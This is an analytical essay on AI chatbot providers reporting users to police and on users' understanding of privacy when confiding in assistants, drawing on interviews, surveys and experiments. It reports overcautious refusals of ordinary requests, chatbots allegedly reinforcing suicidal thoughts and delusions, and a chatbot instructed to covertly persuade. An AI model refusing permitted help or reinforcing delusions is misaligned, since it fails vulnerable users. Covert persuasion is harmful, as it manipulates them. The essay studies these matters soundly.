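In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might contact the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, its software had flagged the account of a user in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to the Canadian police, the user, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

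O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a case even if the user never mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the user had later used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the user's name became public. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

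According to the letter, OpenAI had made these changes over the previous several months. Even a careful reader of the August post could not have learned from it that reviewers were now applying its test less strictly.

The statement of 28 April kept the looser criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users will find it hard to tell which conversations meet these criteria. OpenAI presumably would not notify the police if Joan only wrote "I could kill him" after a bad meeting, but it might if she wrote it the day after mentioning that she had bought a gun.

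OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country, and no count of how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI publishes more about government requests for user data. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. There were 10 in the previous half-year, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of them, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures.

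To show that its referrals were disrupting violent plans, OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, so his detention began in June, before the quarter that the figure covers. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Such an omission would matter to anyone who confides in an assistant, because a dark remark can read quite differently without the question that prompted it.

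### Suicide and the police

OpenAI treats suicide differently from harm to others. In the August 2025 post, it wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for people's privacy. The April 2026 statement again mentions the police only for harm to others. For self-harm, it mentions helplines, encouragement to get professional or emergency help, and messages to parents or a trusted contact.

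The policy is probably the same today, but OpenAI's clearest statement of it is more than a year old, and the word "currently" left OpenAI free to change it. According to the Trusted Contact help page, OpenAI may also share information connected with that feature with the authorities when necessary to protect safety. If Joan wrote only about harming herself, OpenAI would probably not call the police. But someone who knows that some crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's agreement might well expect it to, and might keep quiet for that reason.

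Some cases involve danger to both the user and others. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. A person with such delusions may write mainly about his own fear.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also reports users to the police. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary".

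In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), Wilkins takes this to mean that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. That is plausible, but it is a lot to infer from one word relayed by a sheriff. She may have known but not thought about it at the time.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This test is broader than the one OpenAI describes. "Any person" would include the user, so the wording permits a report about suicide, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic makes such reports.

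The policy also doesn't describe how staff decide. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold or said who decides or how quickly. He describes another case, from August, in which a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him. Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but he wants to know what rule it followed.

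It is even less clear what happens with the other assistants. Staff or contractors may read those chats too, but that doesn't establish whether anyone would then call a relative or the police. Users of Gemini, Meta AI or Grok can't assume that OpenAI's rules apply to them.

### Pressure to do more, and fear of being reported

Families and officials have pushed the companies to intervene more. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 sued OpenAI, accusing it of reinforcing his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied this and argued that he had got around its safety measures. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the lawsuit led to OpenAI's protections for teenagers, which in turn led to Trusted Contact. The article also reports that a father is suing Google, claiming that Gemini drew his adult son into a delusional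 relationship and contributed to his suicide. These are allegations, but they make it hard for a company to defend doing nothing when it notices a crisis.

On 3 December 2026, a group of 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others about gun violence. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental-health crisis teams. They also want a "crisis protocol" that applies when a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, and that the user could not turn off by calling the conversation role-play. Disregarding claims of role-play would protect some people who are hiding a real plan behind a story, but it would also trigger the protocol for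 some novelists.

Many users reacted angrily in 2025 when they learned that OpenAI might report them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected their objections. Some said that armed police often make a mental-health crisis worse, and that officers had killed a man in crisis earlier that year. Others warned that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and get the police to raid the enemy's home. Others predicted that public pressure would extend the reporting to self-harm. OpenAI doesn't seem to have extended it, but the prosecutors' letter, which covers suicidal as well as violent intent, is that kind of pressure.

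A company that had good evidence of a planned shooting and didn't tell the police would be hard to forgive, and after Tumbler Ridge few people would defend a rule that required a named target before reporting a user. But loosening the rule also means reporting more people who were joking, exaggerating or thinking aloud, and the Florida and San Francisco cases suggest that users don't always think about who might read what they type.

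Telling users in advance that staff may read threats and pass them to the police should be less controversial. Warning a man that a report about him is on its way could help him carry out an attack, but a general notice gives him very little information that he couldn't find in the privacy policy. The notice might discourage some people from talking about violent thoughts they would never act on, which is a real drawback because talking may be what helps them. But they would be deciding for themselves what to confide, a choice OpenAI already gives users before it alerts a friend.

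## What interviews and diaries show about users' understanding

A user can consent to the rules described so far only if she has some idea they exist. Long interviews are the best way to find out what people think happens to their chats and why they think it.

Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024. All used a general-purpose chatbot for mental-health support at least once a month, and most used ChatGPT. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. In the interviews, they asked about everyday use before bringing up data. The groups in the table overlap.

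| What participants said or did | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Had only a vague idea of how companies store or use their chats | 17 |
| Never read the privacy policies | 13 |
| Worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats | 13 |
| Took no steps to protect their privacy | 11 |
| Took some protective step | 10 |
| Found professional help too expensive or otherwise out of reach | 10 |
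| Wanted the chatbot to notice talk about mental health and offer privacy prompts | 9 |
| Believed that HIPAA or similar laws protected their chats | 7 |
| Took no steps because relief now outweighed possible harm later | 7 |

We need surveys, rather than these interview counts, to learn how common a belief is. Seven out of 21 is a third, but that share may not hold for the public, because the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and its members tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology. Interviews can show how people arrive at a belief, which anyone who wants to correct a mistaken one needs to know.

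### Why some people thought health-privacy law applied

The people who believed they were legally protected had different reasons. One man thought that since the chatbot had "a database of research", it should also have "all the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". Another expected Gemini to be intelligent enough to recognise that his information was sensitive. A woman had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and she assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar: "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit."

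Her mistake is the most worrying of the three because the mere existence of the terms reassured her, even though they hadn't informed her. She knew what a consent step looks like in therapy, and she thought clicking to accept the terms was one.

Some of these beliefs may have formed during the interview. A person who has never thought about the law will often give a plausible guess when a researcher asks. The guess still shows that she doesn't know the answer, but it can't have been her reason for confiding. Other participants guessed the opposite, including a woman who doubted that any law protected her chats.

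### Empathy and accountability

Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability. On this account, when a chatbot responds like a caring therapist, people assume that somebody has a therapist's duties. This is plausible, but the participants' own explanations support it only modestly. The three people above pointed to the chatbot's knowledge, intelligence and terms, and none mentioned its warmth.

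Some of the same researchers later studied empathy more directly in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, they interviewed another 21 Americans, all of whom had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Almost all described this empathy as a programmed imitation, and almost all said they told the chatbot more when it seemed empathic. Some had talked about grief and trauma. One man found it easier to confide because the chatbot had no real empathy, so there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of.

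A few participants expected a more empathic chatbot to protect their data better. One had used a chatbot called Flourish and reasoned that a company that advertised its product as empathic would make security a priority, but he assumed that his chats with ChatGPT were not private. His trust seems to have come at least as much from the product's purpose as from its conversational style.

An assistant's warm manner probably gets people to say more, but most of them seem to know they are talking to a machine, so telling them this would not give them new information.

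### Privacy from other people and privacy from the company

Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 American adults who used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week. They interviewed all 18 at the start. Eight people then kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview. Participants often told the assistant things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgment. The researchers call this sense of privacy illusory, because courts can demand the chats and companies' terms allow them to share the chats and use them to train models.

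This is partly because people care about two kinds of privacy. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, Chiu and Foote (2026) borrow a distinction between horizontal privacy, which is privacy from other people, and vertical privacy, which is privacy from companies and governments. A general assistant offers a lot of horizontal privacy but not much vertical privacy. Joan's colleagues will not hear about her panic attacks from ChatGPT, so if she is worried about them finding out, she is right to feel safer confiding in it than talking in the office kitchen.

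The same pattern appears in Britain. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 frequent users, most of them young and living in the UK, and collected 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts from them. Seventeen felt safer with AI than with people because they believed it would not judge them or pass on what they said. One thought AI was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". Only six expressed concern about losing control of their personal data.

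Users of companion chatbots may be warier of the company behind the product than users of general assistants are. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 companion chatbot users, mostly of Replika, in February and March 2025. The interviewees confided a great deal but held some things back because a company was involved, and many still felt powerless over what it did with their data. Perhaps people are more likely to think about privacy at the start when they choose an app for intimate conversation than when they open ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet. The samples are too small and too different to test this.

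### Why feelings seem safer than card numbers

Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for a pattern in how people ranked their secrets. Participants knew that their troubles were personal, but they struggled to imagine how anyone could exploit them, whereas the misuse of a credit card number is easier to picture. One man felt better about confiding because he hadn't typed in any financial information. Another had kept his struggles with his weight from his wife to avoid burdening her, yet he thought a hacker would be disappointed by his data because "my life is nothing special".

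The risks people imagined also affected what they disclosed. People who imagined hackers often left out names and other identifying details, while those who imagined an employer or insurer finding out were anxious but seldom changed what they typed.

Of the ten who took precautions, one woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. Others left out dates, used a VPN (which hides a computer's network address) or found the setting that stops their chats from being used for training. Changing the names in a story helps if a stranger comes across the chat, but it gives little protection from a company that knows whose account it is. These participants said their precautions made them much more comfortable confiding, so some may have revealed more than they would have without any.

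### Relational drift

Joan's shift from a work email to her panic attacks is an example of what Vecchione and colleagues call "relational drift", a term they borrow from a 2026 paper by Wei. A user asks about a person instead of a task and gets an immediate, attentive reply. She asks again, and over time she comes to expect such replies and brings the assistant problems she would once have kept to herself or taken to a friend. One participant could not remember how the drift had started and noticed it only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

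Nine of Volpato and colleagues' 24 participants also started with other uses and moved into emotional use "accidentally" or "unintentionally", as they described it. One had begun almost as a joke. The change can also be sudden. A woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* had used ChatGPT for administrative tasks until one of her parents died in an accident, after which her conversations with it became very personal.

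Drift makes it hard for users to keep different kinds of conversation separate. One of Cao and colleagues' participants had asked an AI chatbot how to handle grief after his father's death. Later, when he wanted a quick answer to something else, he sometimes got sympathy, apparently because of the earlier messages. He knew he could open a new chat, but he didn't always bother. Joan could also have opened a new chat in her third week, but it probably wouldn't have occurred to her.

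Most of this evidence comes from people recalling something they say they didn't notice at the time. Diaries are better because people write them soon after each conversation, but keeping a diary makes people pay attention to a habit they might otherwise ignore. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and only eight of their participants kept a diary.

### Knowing more without being more careful

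Vecchione and colleagues charted participants' knowledge of data practices against their concern and found no dependable link between the two. Some people knew a lot and worried little. Knowledgeable participants did not reliably take protective measures either.

Some users had given up on protecting their data. One woman assumed that the company would take her data whatever she did, so she might as well get some benefit from the chatbot. Five of Kwesi and colleagues' participants likewise thought that any precaution was pointless. Five wanted to contribute their data, including a Replika user who hoped that training on her experiences might spare other people the same suffering. She comes closer than most to having authorised the use of her data, since she wanted it used for a particular purpose.

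Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants did use what they knew about privacy to choose a product, preferring Claude to ChatGPT because of Anthropic's promises at the time. But Anthropic has trained on consumer chats by default since September 2025, so anyone who chose Claude earlier to avoid training would have had to notice the change and opt out.

Results from eighteen volunteers can't establish that knowledge has no effect in general. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a broadly similar result from a questionnaire given to Chinese middle-school students, which found no statistically significant effect of AI literacy on trust. However, trust is not the same as carelessness, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one.

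### When there is nobody else to ask

Some people confide in an assistant because they have few other options. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate that the online service BetterHelp offered. Others had lost their insurance, faced waiting lists of several months, or had not found a therapist after moving to a new country. A remote worker relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another wished she had a person to talk things through with and said she wouldn't wish her situation on anybody. Kwesi and colleagues spoke to a transgender woman in a rural area who had no friends and few therapists nearby.

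Other users had alternatives, weighed them and chose the assistant. Some didn't want to tire out their friends, some feared being judged, and some thought their troubles too small for a counsellor. One man distrusted therapists because he thought they held back help to sell more appointments.

A woman who could not afford a counsellor told Kwesi and colleagues that she had not been thinking about what AI might do in future. She was asking, "How can I help myself right now?" The researchers call decisions like hers "emergency privacy trade-offs" and argue that distress makes people less able to weigh distant risks. That may well be true, but choosing certain relief over a small, uncertain risk can also be sensible. Consent is still a problem because 17 of the 21 participants had too vague an idea of what happens to their data to judge whether the risk was small.

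Vecchione and colleagues argue that laws requiring disclosure assume better-informed users would choose differently, whereas their participants already knew they were talking to a machine and recognised many of the risks, but lacked options.

This is a good argument against expecting a notice to make people stop confiding, but a less convincing one against informing them. The same participants varied widely in how much they knew about data practices. A person with nobody else to talk to can still leave out her employer's name, start a temporary chat or pick a different company. Even people with few alternatives should be informed, just as a doctor has to explain the side effects to a patient who has only one drug left to try.

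### Reactions to safety interventions

Interviews about safety interventions are scarce, and the main study, *Beyond the Single Turn*, covers only refusals and referrals. It surveyed 32 American users and 21 mental-health professionals in August 2025. Thirteen of the users had been refused when they wanted support. The study later interviewed six users and ten professionals at length.

Several users took refusals personally, even when they knew they had no reason to. One felt "kind of betrayed" when ChatGPT would not help him in an online quarrel, although he knew it was only a machine with safety rules. Another mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and when the assistant replied that it could not give medical advice, he began to wonder what "they're gonna use the information for". The awkward safety message, unlike the privacy policy, made him think about who might be receiving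 his words, but only after he had typed them.

One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help, but he later decided that it had done the right thing. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A woman with a disability was much more reluctant to call 988, the US crisis line, because she feared a police visit. She also preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because she could at least tell what was happening.

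In the study, users rated examples of refusals slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and professionals rated them slightly above it. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so they were probably worse than the average refusal.

Other studies add single cases. One person in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which collected accounts of using AI in a mental-health crisis, was frustrated that the assistant "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. About one in six respondents ended the same way, which the researchers count as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. When one of Volpato and colleagues' participants described a traumatic childhood experience to ChatGPT, the message was flagged under OpenAI's content policy. Luo and colleagues quote a woman who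 was disappointed by a cold, "official" reply urging her to seek medical help. They suspect that such users don't recognise the reply as a safeguard and conclude that the assistant has turned cold.

The account that most resembles routing comes from a man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT. He said that after OpenAI withdrew the model it ran on, the companion began telling him they couldn't talk about certain things, and he felt the company had "lobotomized" it.

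The interviews and diaries don't show how people react when they learn that an employee has read their chat, or that the company has alerted a relative or the police. These are the interventions users would have the most reason to want to know about beforehand.

### Teenagers and users in other countries

Interviews with teenagers don't answer the main questions either. The Chinese researchers followed their questionnaire with 15 interviews, mostly with users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, to find out why certain traits did not affect trust as predicted. In *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025), 14 young people acted out scenarios with a prototype that kept no session logs. This was a responsible way to run the study, but it can't show what teenagers think happens when they confide in ChatGPT at home.

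*Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops in Australia in which 32 young people discussed Mia, a chatbot first designed for professionals in youth services. One theme was "I need to know what's under the hood". However, the participants were discussing a mental-health product, and a teenager who opens Gemini for her homework may never think to ask how it works.

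### What users asked for

Nine participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to recognise when a conversation turned to mental health and to offer privacy options at that point. One suggested a pop-up that would call the conversation private and ask whether to proceed. Another imagined a "support mode" that would explain confidentiality straight away and let the user delete the conversation afterwards. She wanted it to appear automatically because "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

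About half of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted to know who could see their conversations. Some wanted to lock sensitive ones with a password, and one wanted an independent body to confirm that deleted chats were really gone. Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing.

People who ask for a pop-up in an interview may click past it at home, and one that calls a chat private would mislead them unless the company changed what it did with the chat. But a support mode would at least appear at the right time. Joan would have seen it in the week she stopped sleeping, when she had something to decide.

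## What surveys and experiments show about expectations, notices and reminders

Surveys can measure how many people share the mistaken beliefs that came up in the interviews, and experiments can test whether a notice changes what people type. Most existing studies are about political persuasion or privacy in general, so applying them to someone like Joan takes some guesswork.

### Stories about shared chats

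Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge short stories about their own chats. In this method, called a factorial vignette experiment, researchers write one story with several blanks, and software fills each blank at random. Over thousands of stories, they can estimate how much each detail shifts people's ratings.

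Seven details of this story varied: who received the chats, where the recipient was based, what it wanted them for, which chats it got, whether the user had agreed or known, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed first. In one possible version, an insurance company in China gets a user's health conversations to personalise advertising, without her knowledge and with her name still in them. Each person read 30 versions and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was, from 0 to 100.

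The table gives the main changes in the average rating. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Change in the story | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the user, instead of asking her first | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Somebody told the user, instead of asking her first | (−0.4) | (+0.2) |
| The chats were not anonymous | −1.4 | (+1.1) |
| Identifying details stayed in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
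| A big tech company received them, instead of a hospital | (+1.3) | (+0.2) |
| The purpose was advertising, instead of improving AI | (−0.7) | (+0.1) |
| The recipient got health chats, instead of all chats | (−0.4) | (+1.3) |

In Tran and colleagues' study, people objected to secrecy, but they rated being told roughly as highly as being asked. Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance mattered most to people, but I don't think their figures show that. The paper prints a t-value of −5.42 for the comparison between being told and being asked, which would make the difference highly significant. The estimate and its standard error give about −0.5, so the printed value is presumably a misprint. On this evidence, a notice would satisfy people as well as a request for permission, which is a problem for the view that consent requires authorisation.

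The estimated appropriateness rating was only 41 out of 100 even when a US hospital asked permission first, received the chats with identifying details removed, and used them to improve AI.

Surprisingly, the recipient, purpose and content made no detectable difference. The estimates are precise enough that a large average gap between a hospital and a tech company is unlikely. The researchers suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, regardless of who receives them. People may also have stopped reading closely after a dozen nearly identical paragraphs. Some random combinations made little sense, such as anonymous chats that still contained identifying details. The result for location is less reliable because the paper's appropriateness figures for China are identical to those for a big tech company, which looks like a copying error.

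These ratings measure stated norms, meaning what people say others should do with their data, rather than behaviour. Respondents give up nothing by calling a story concerning, and the stories begin after the user has already typed something. In the same survey, 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average people doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 27 percent used ChatGPT for mental-health support. Some of them may have thought the help was worth the risk.

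### What users in Britain and America know

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 29 percent knew they could opt out of training, and 7 percent had done so. About 24 percent said they had read a privacy policy. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers cite another UK study in which fewer than 1 percent of people clicked on one.

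The survey also described ten things that could happen to a chat and asked people whether they thought each was possible, whether they had considered it before, and how much it concerned them.

| Scenario | Thought it possible | Had considered it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read chats | 91% | 40% | 25% |
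| The authorities use chats as evidence | 93% | 46% | 29% |
| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health | 92% | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions about a user's finances | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Hackers leak chats with names and email addresses | 94% | 52% | 63% |

In the first two columns, nine in ten people agreed that staff could read chats once somebody raised the idea, but only four in ten had thought of it before. This gap matters for consent because someone who has never considered the possibility can't have taken it into account when deciding what to type. A survey that asked only "could staff read your chats?" would have made users look very well informed.

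Many people also misunderstood the controls. When shown a mock-up of the training setting, 54 percent correctly said that opting out affects only future training, 36 percent thought it would also erase what the model had already learned from them, and 10 percent thought it would do nothing. Deleting chats was the most common precaution, taken by 31 percent. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete chats permanently, but 76 percent of the sample expected this to happen immediately, and 43 percent expected the model to lose within days what it had learned.

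The UK results also fit poorly with the vignette experiment, because how the data would be used made a great difference to the UK respondents. Far more of them worried about credit agencies than about training. This is probably because the UK scenarios described consequences, such as a worse credit score, while the vignettes named a purpose in a few words. People may care how their data is used mainly when they can see the harm.

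Results from the United States are similar but come from a weaker sample. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, recruited 267 chatbot users through social media, friends and colleagues. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about data practices before using a chatbot, 2.38 for reviewing privacy policies, and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly. Most had a university degree, so there is little reason to think the wider public feels better informed.

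An earlier study, *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), found similar gaps, with 27 percent of participants not understanding how chatbot providers handle data. But it had only 41 participants, mostly students, staff and alumni of a university, and companies' practices have changed a good deal since.

### A warning before the message goes out

Some of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees wanted privacy prompts at the moment they needed them. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tried something similar with ten computing students in the United States. The students used an imitation of ChatGPT to write emails, sort complaints and search long documents that contained invented personal details. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

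In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody opened the privacy settings. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, address, Social Security number or similar detail. The student could remove the detail, replace it with a fake one or, in some cases, make it vaguer. The panel also had shortcuts to the settings for training and memory.

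Nine students used the chatbot for much of their work in that session. Three of them anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four also began removing details themselves before sending. Five students used at least one of the two settings.

That is a large change for a small group, but every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of it. Students could also tell from the panel what the study was about. The tasks were office work with made-up data. One student didn't mind sharing a date of birth and phone number because they were "just my details".

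The study suggests that relying on such panels is risky when people confide in an assistant. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details unflagged to see whether students would protect them anyway. Only one student looked for unflagged details. Four others noticed some or suspected they were there, but did nothing. A panel like this would have flagged the name of Joan's manager but not her panic attacks, and she might have assumed that anything unflagged was safe to send.

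Students also tended to keep any details they thought the chatbot needed for the task. This works well for a housing contract, where the social security number is irrelevant to the question. Joan can leave out her employer's name, but not her panic attacks, because they are what she is asking about.

The settings had mixed effects too. One student said she would opt out of training, but after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's own, she decided to keep sharing. Another opted out, switched off memory and then stopped anonymising his messages because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to test whether people see a notice and also what they reveal afterwards.

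### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Some notices concern what the system is rather than data. WUWM (2026) reported that states such as New York and California are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real people.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent AI label on 1,500 British adults in July. Each person had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for some government policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and the researchers varied only what people saw around it:

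| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim | 6.3 points |

The label alone had essentially no effect on persuasion, and it did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. Of those who saw the label, 98 percent remembered it afterwards, but at least 98 percent of people in every group, with or without the label, knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller notice gave people new information and roughly halved the persuasion. It also made them rate the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale.

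Participants in this experiment did not confide anything, their conversations lasted two to six turns, and the researchers chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade. Still, the result fits the interviews, whose participants mostly knew they were talking to a machine. Cao and colleagues found that people opened up because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help. A reminder that it is a machine would not change either reason. A notice that staff may read the conversation is more likely to change what people type, because many of them don't know this.

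The experiment also used a single notice in a single conversation, so it didn't test repeated reminders during a long one. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in a February 2026 opinion article that compulsory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

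The argument that reminders cause harm mainly concerns lonely people. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else may feel worse each time it reminds her that it isn't a person. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo raises a more alarming worry, mentioning a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. A single case can't establish that reminders cause such thoughts, and the researchers don't claim that reminders are always bad. They expect less harm in less emotional conversations and think that careful wording and timing could help.

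This is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and the two researchers present it as a reason for more research. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The British experiment is slightly reassuring because the label didn't make people feel colder towards the chatbot. But its participants were ordinary adults discussing policy, while the worry is about isolated people in distress.

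"I am an AI" is also a different message from "I am not a therapist" or "I can't tell whether you are in danger". Joan knows she is talking to an AI, but she may not have thought about the other two points, and the British experiment didn't test those messages.

### What people with mental-health problems want to hear

People in distress seem to want honesty about such limits. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental-health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Respondents rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's replies on a five-point scale. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked first (4.46), openness about the limits of privacy second (4.34), and emotional warmth last (3.99).

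This only partly answers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern. The respondents are the kind of people they worry about, but people asked about honesty in a survey may picture a frank answer to a question rather than a banner that returns every few hours. Respondents also rated warmth highly in absolute terms, so a blunt disclaimer that spoiled it would take away something they value.

Some people in the survey had been promised confidentiality by a chatbot, and they tended to rely on AI more, with a modest correlation of 0.28. The promise may have encouraged the reliance, or heavier reliance may have led people to ask for the promise. A general assistant's promise of confidentiality would usually be untrue.

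Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six replies to a user who says she is thinking about killing herself. The most popular reply acknowledged what she had said and then showed standard crisis resources. People disagreed about immediately connecting her to a human, which 22 percent ranked first and 25 percent ranked last.

The researchers then scored, from −3 to +3, how far each person preferred the three replies that offered resources or a human to the three that continued the conversation. The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. So the people most likely to receive a safety intervention were the least keen on one, though as a group they were close to indifferent.

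A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, the mildest intervention, to 89 percent of participants, and they strongly approved of it. But those who got such suggestions more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The suggestions may not have caused this, because people with supportive friends may mention them more often, which would lead the chatbot to suggest talking to them.

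### Where surveys and interviews agree and clash

In both kinds of study, most users don't read the policies and have only a vague idea of what happens to their chats. Both also find that people are more reluctant to share financial information than their feelings. In the UK survey, which asked about information relevant to the task, 93 percent were not at all willing to give a chatbot their banking details, compared with 33 percent for their personal life and relationships and 21 percent for their medical history.

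The studies seem to disagree about whether people feel their chats are private. Many interviewees felt safe confiding, whereas Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, and Gumusel and colleagues' respondents had little confidence in how chatbots handle data. Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. The interviewees were mostly thinking of privacy from other people, while the surveys asked about data, so the same person could easily give both answers.

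The studies disagree more about why people confide in AI. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees could not afford or find a therapist. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of respondents were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62 percent, was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. Only 31 percent said they couldn't afford professional support. The list of reasons had more items about relationships than about access, which may have tilted the result somewhat. But the result still weakens the claim that users have no real choice, because many of these people had a professional to talk to and chose to tell a chatbot some things instead.

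Of them, 21 percent said one reason was fear of what would happen if they told a professional. They were using AI partly to avoid hospital, the police or some other official response. If the provider may also alert someone, they have more reason than most users to want to know beforehand.

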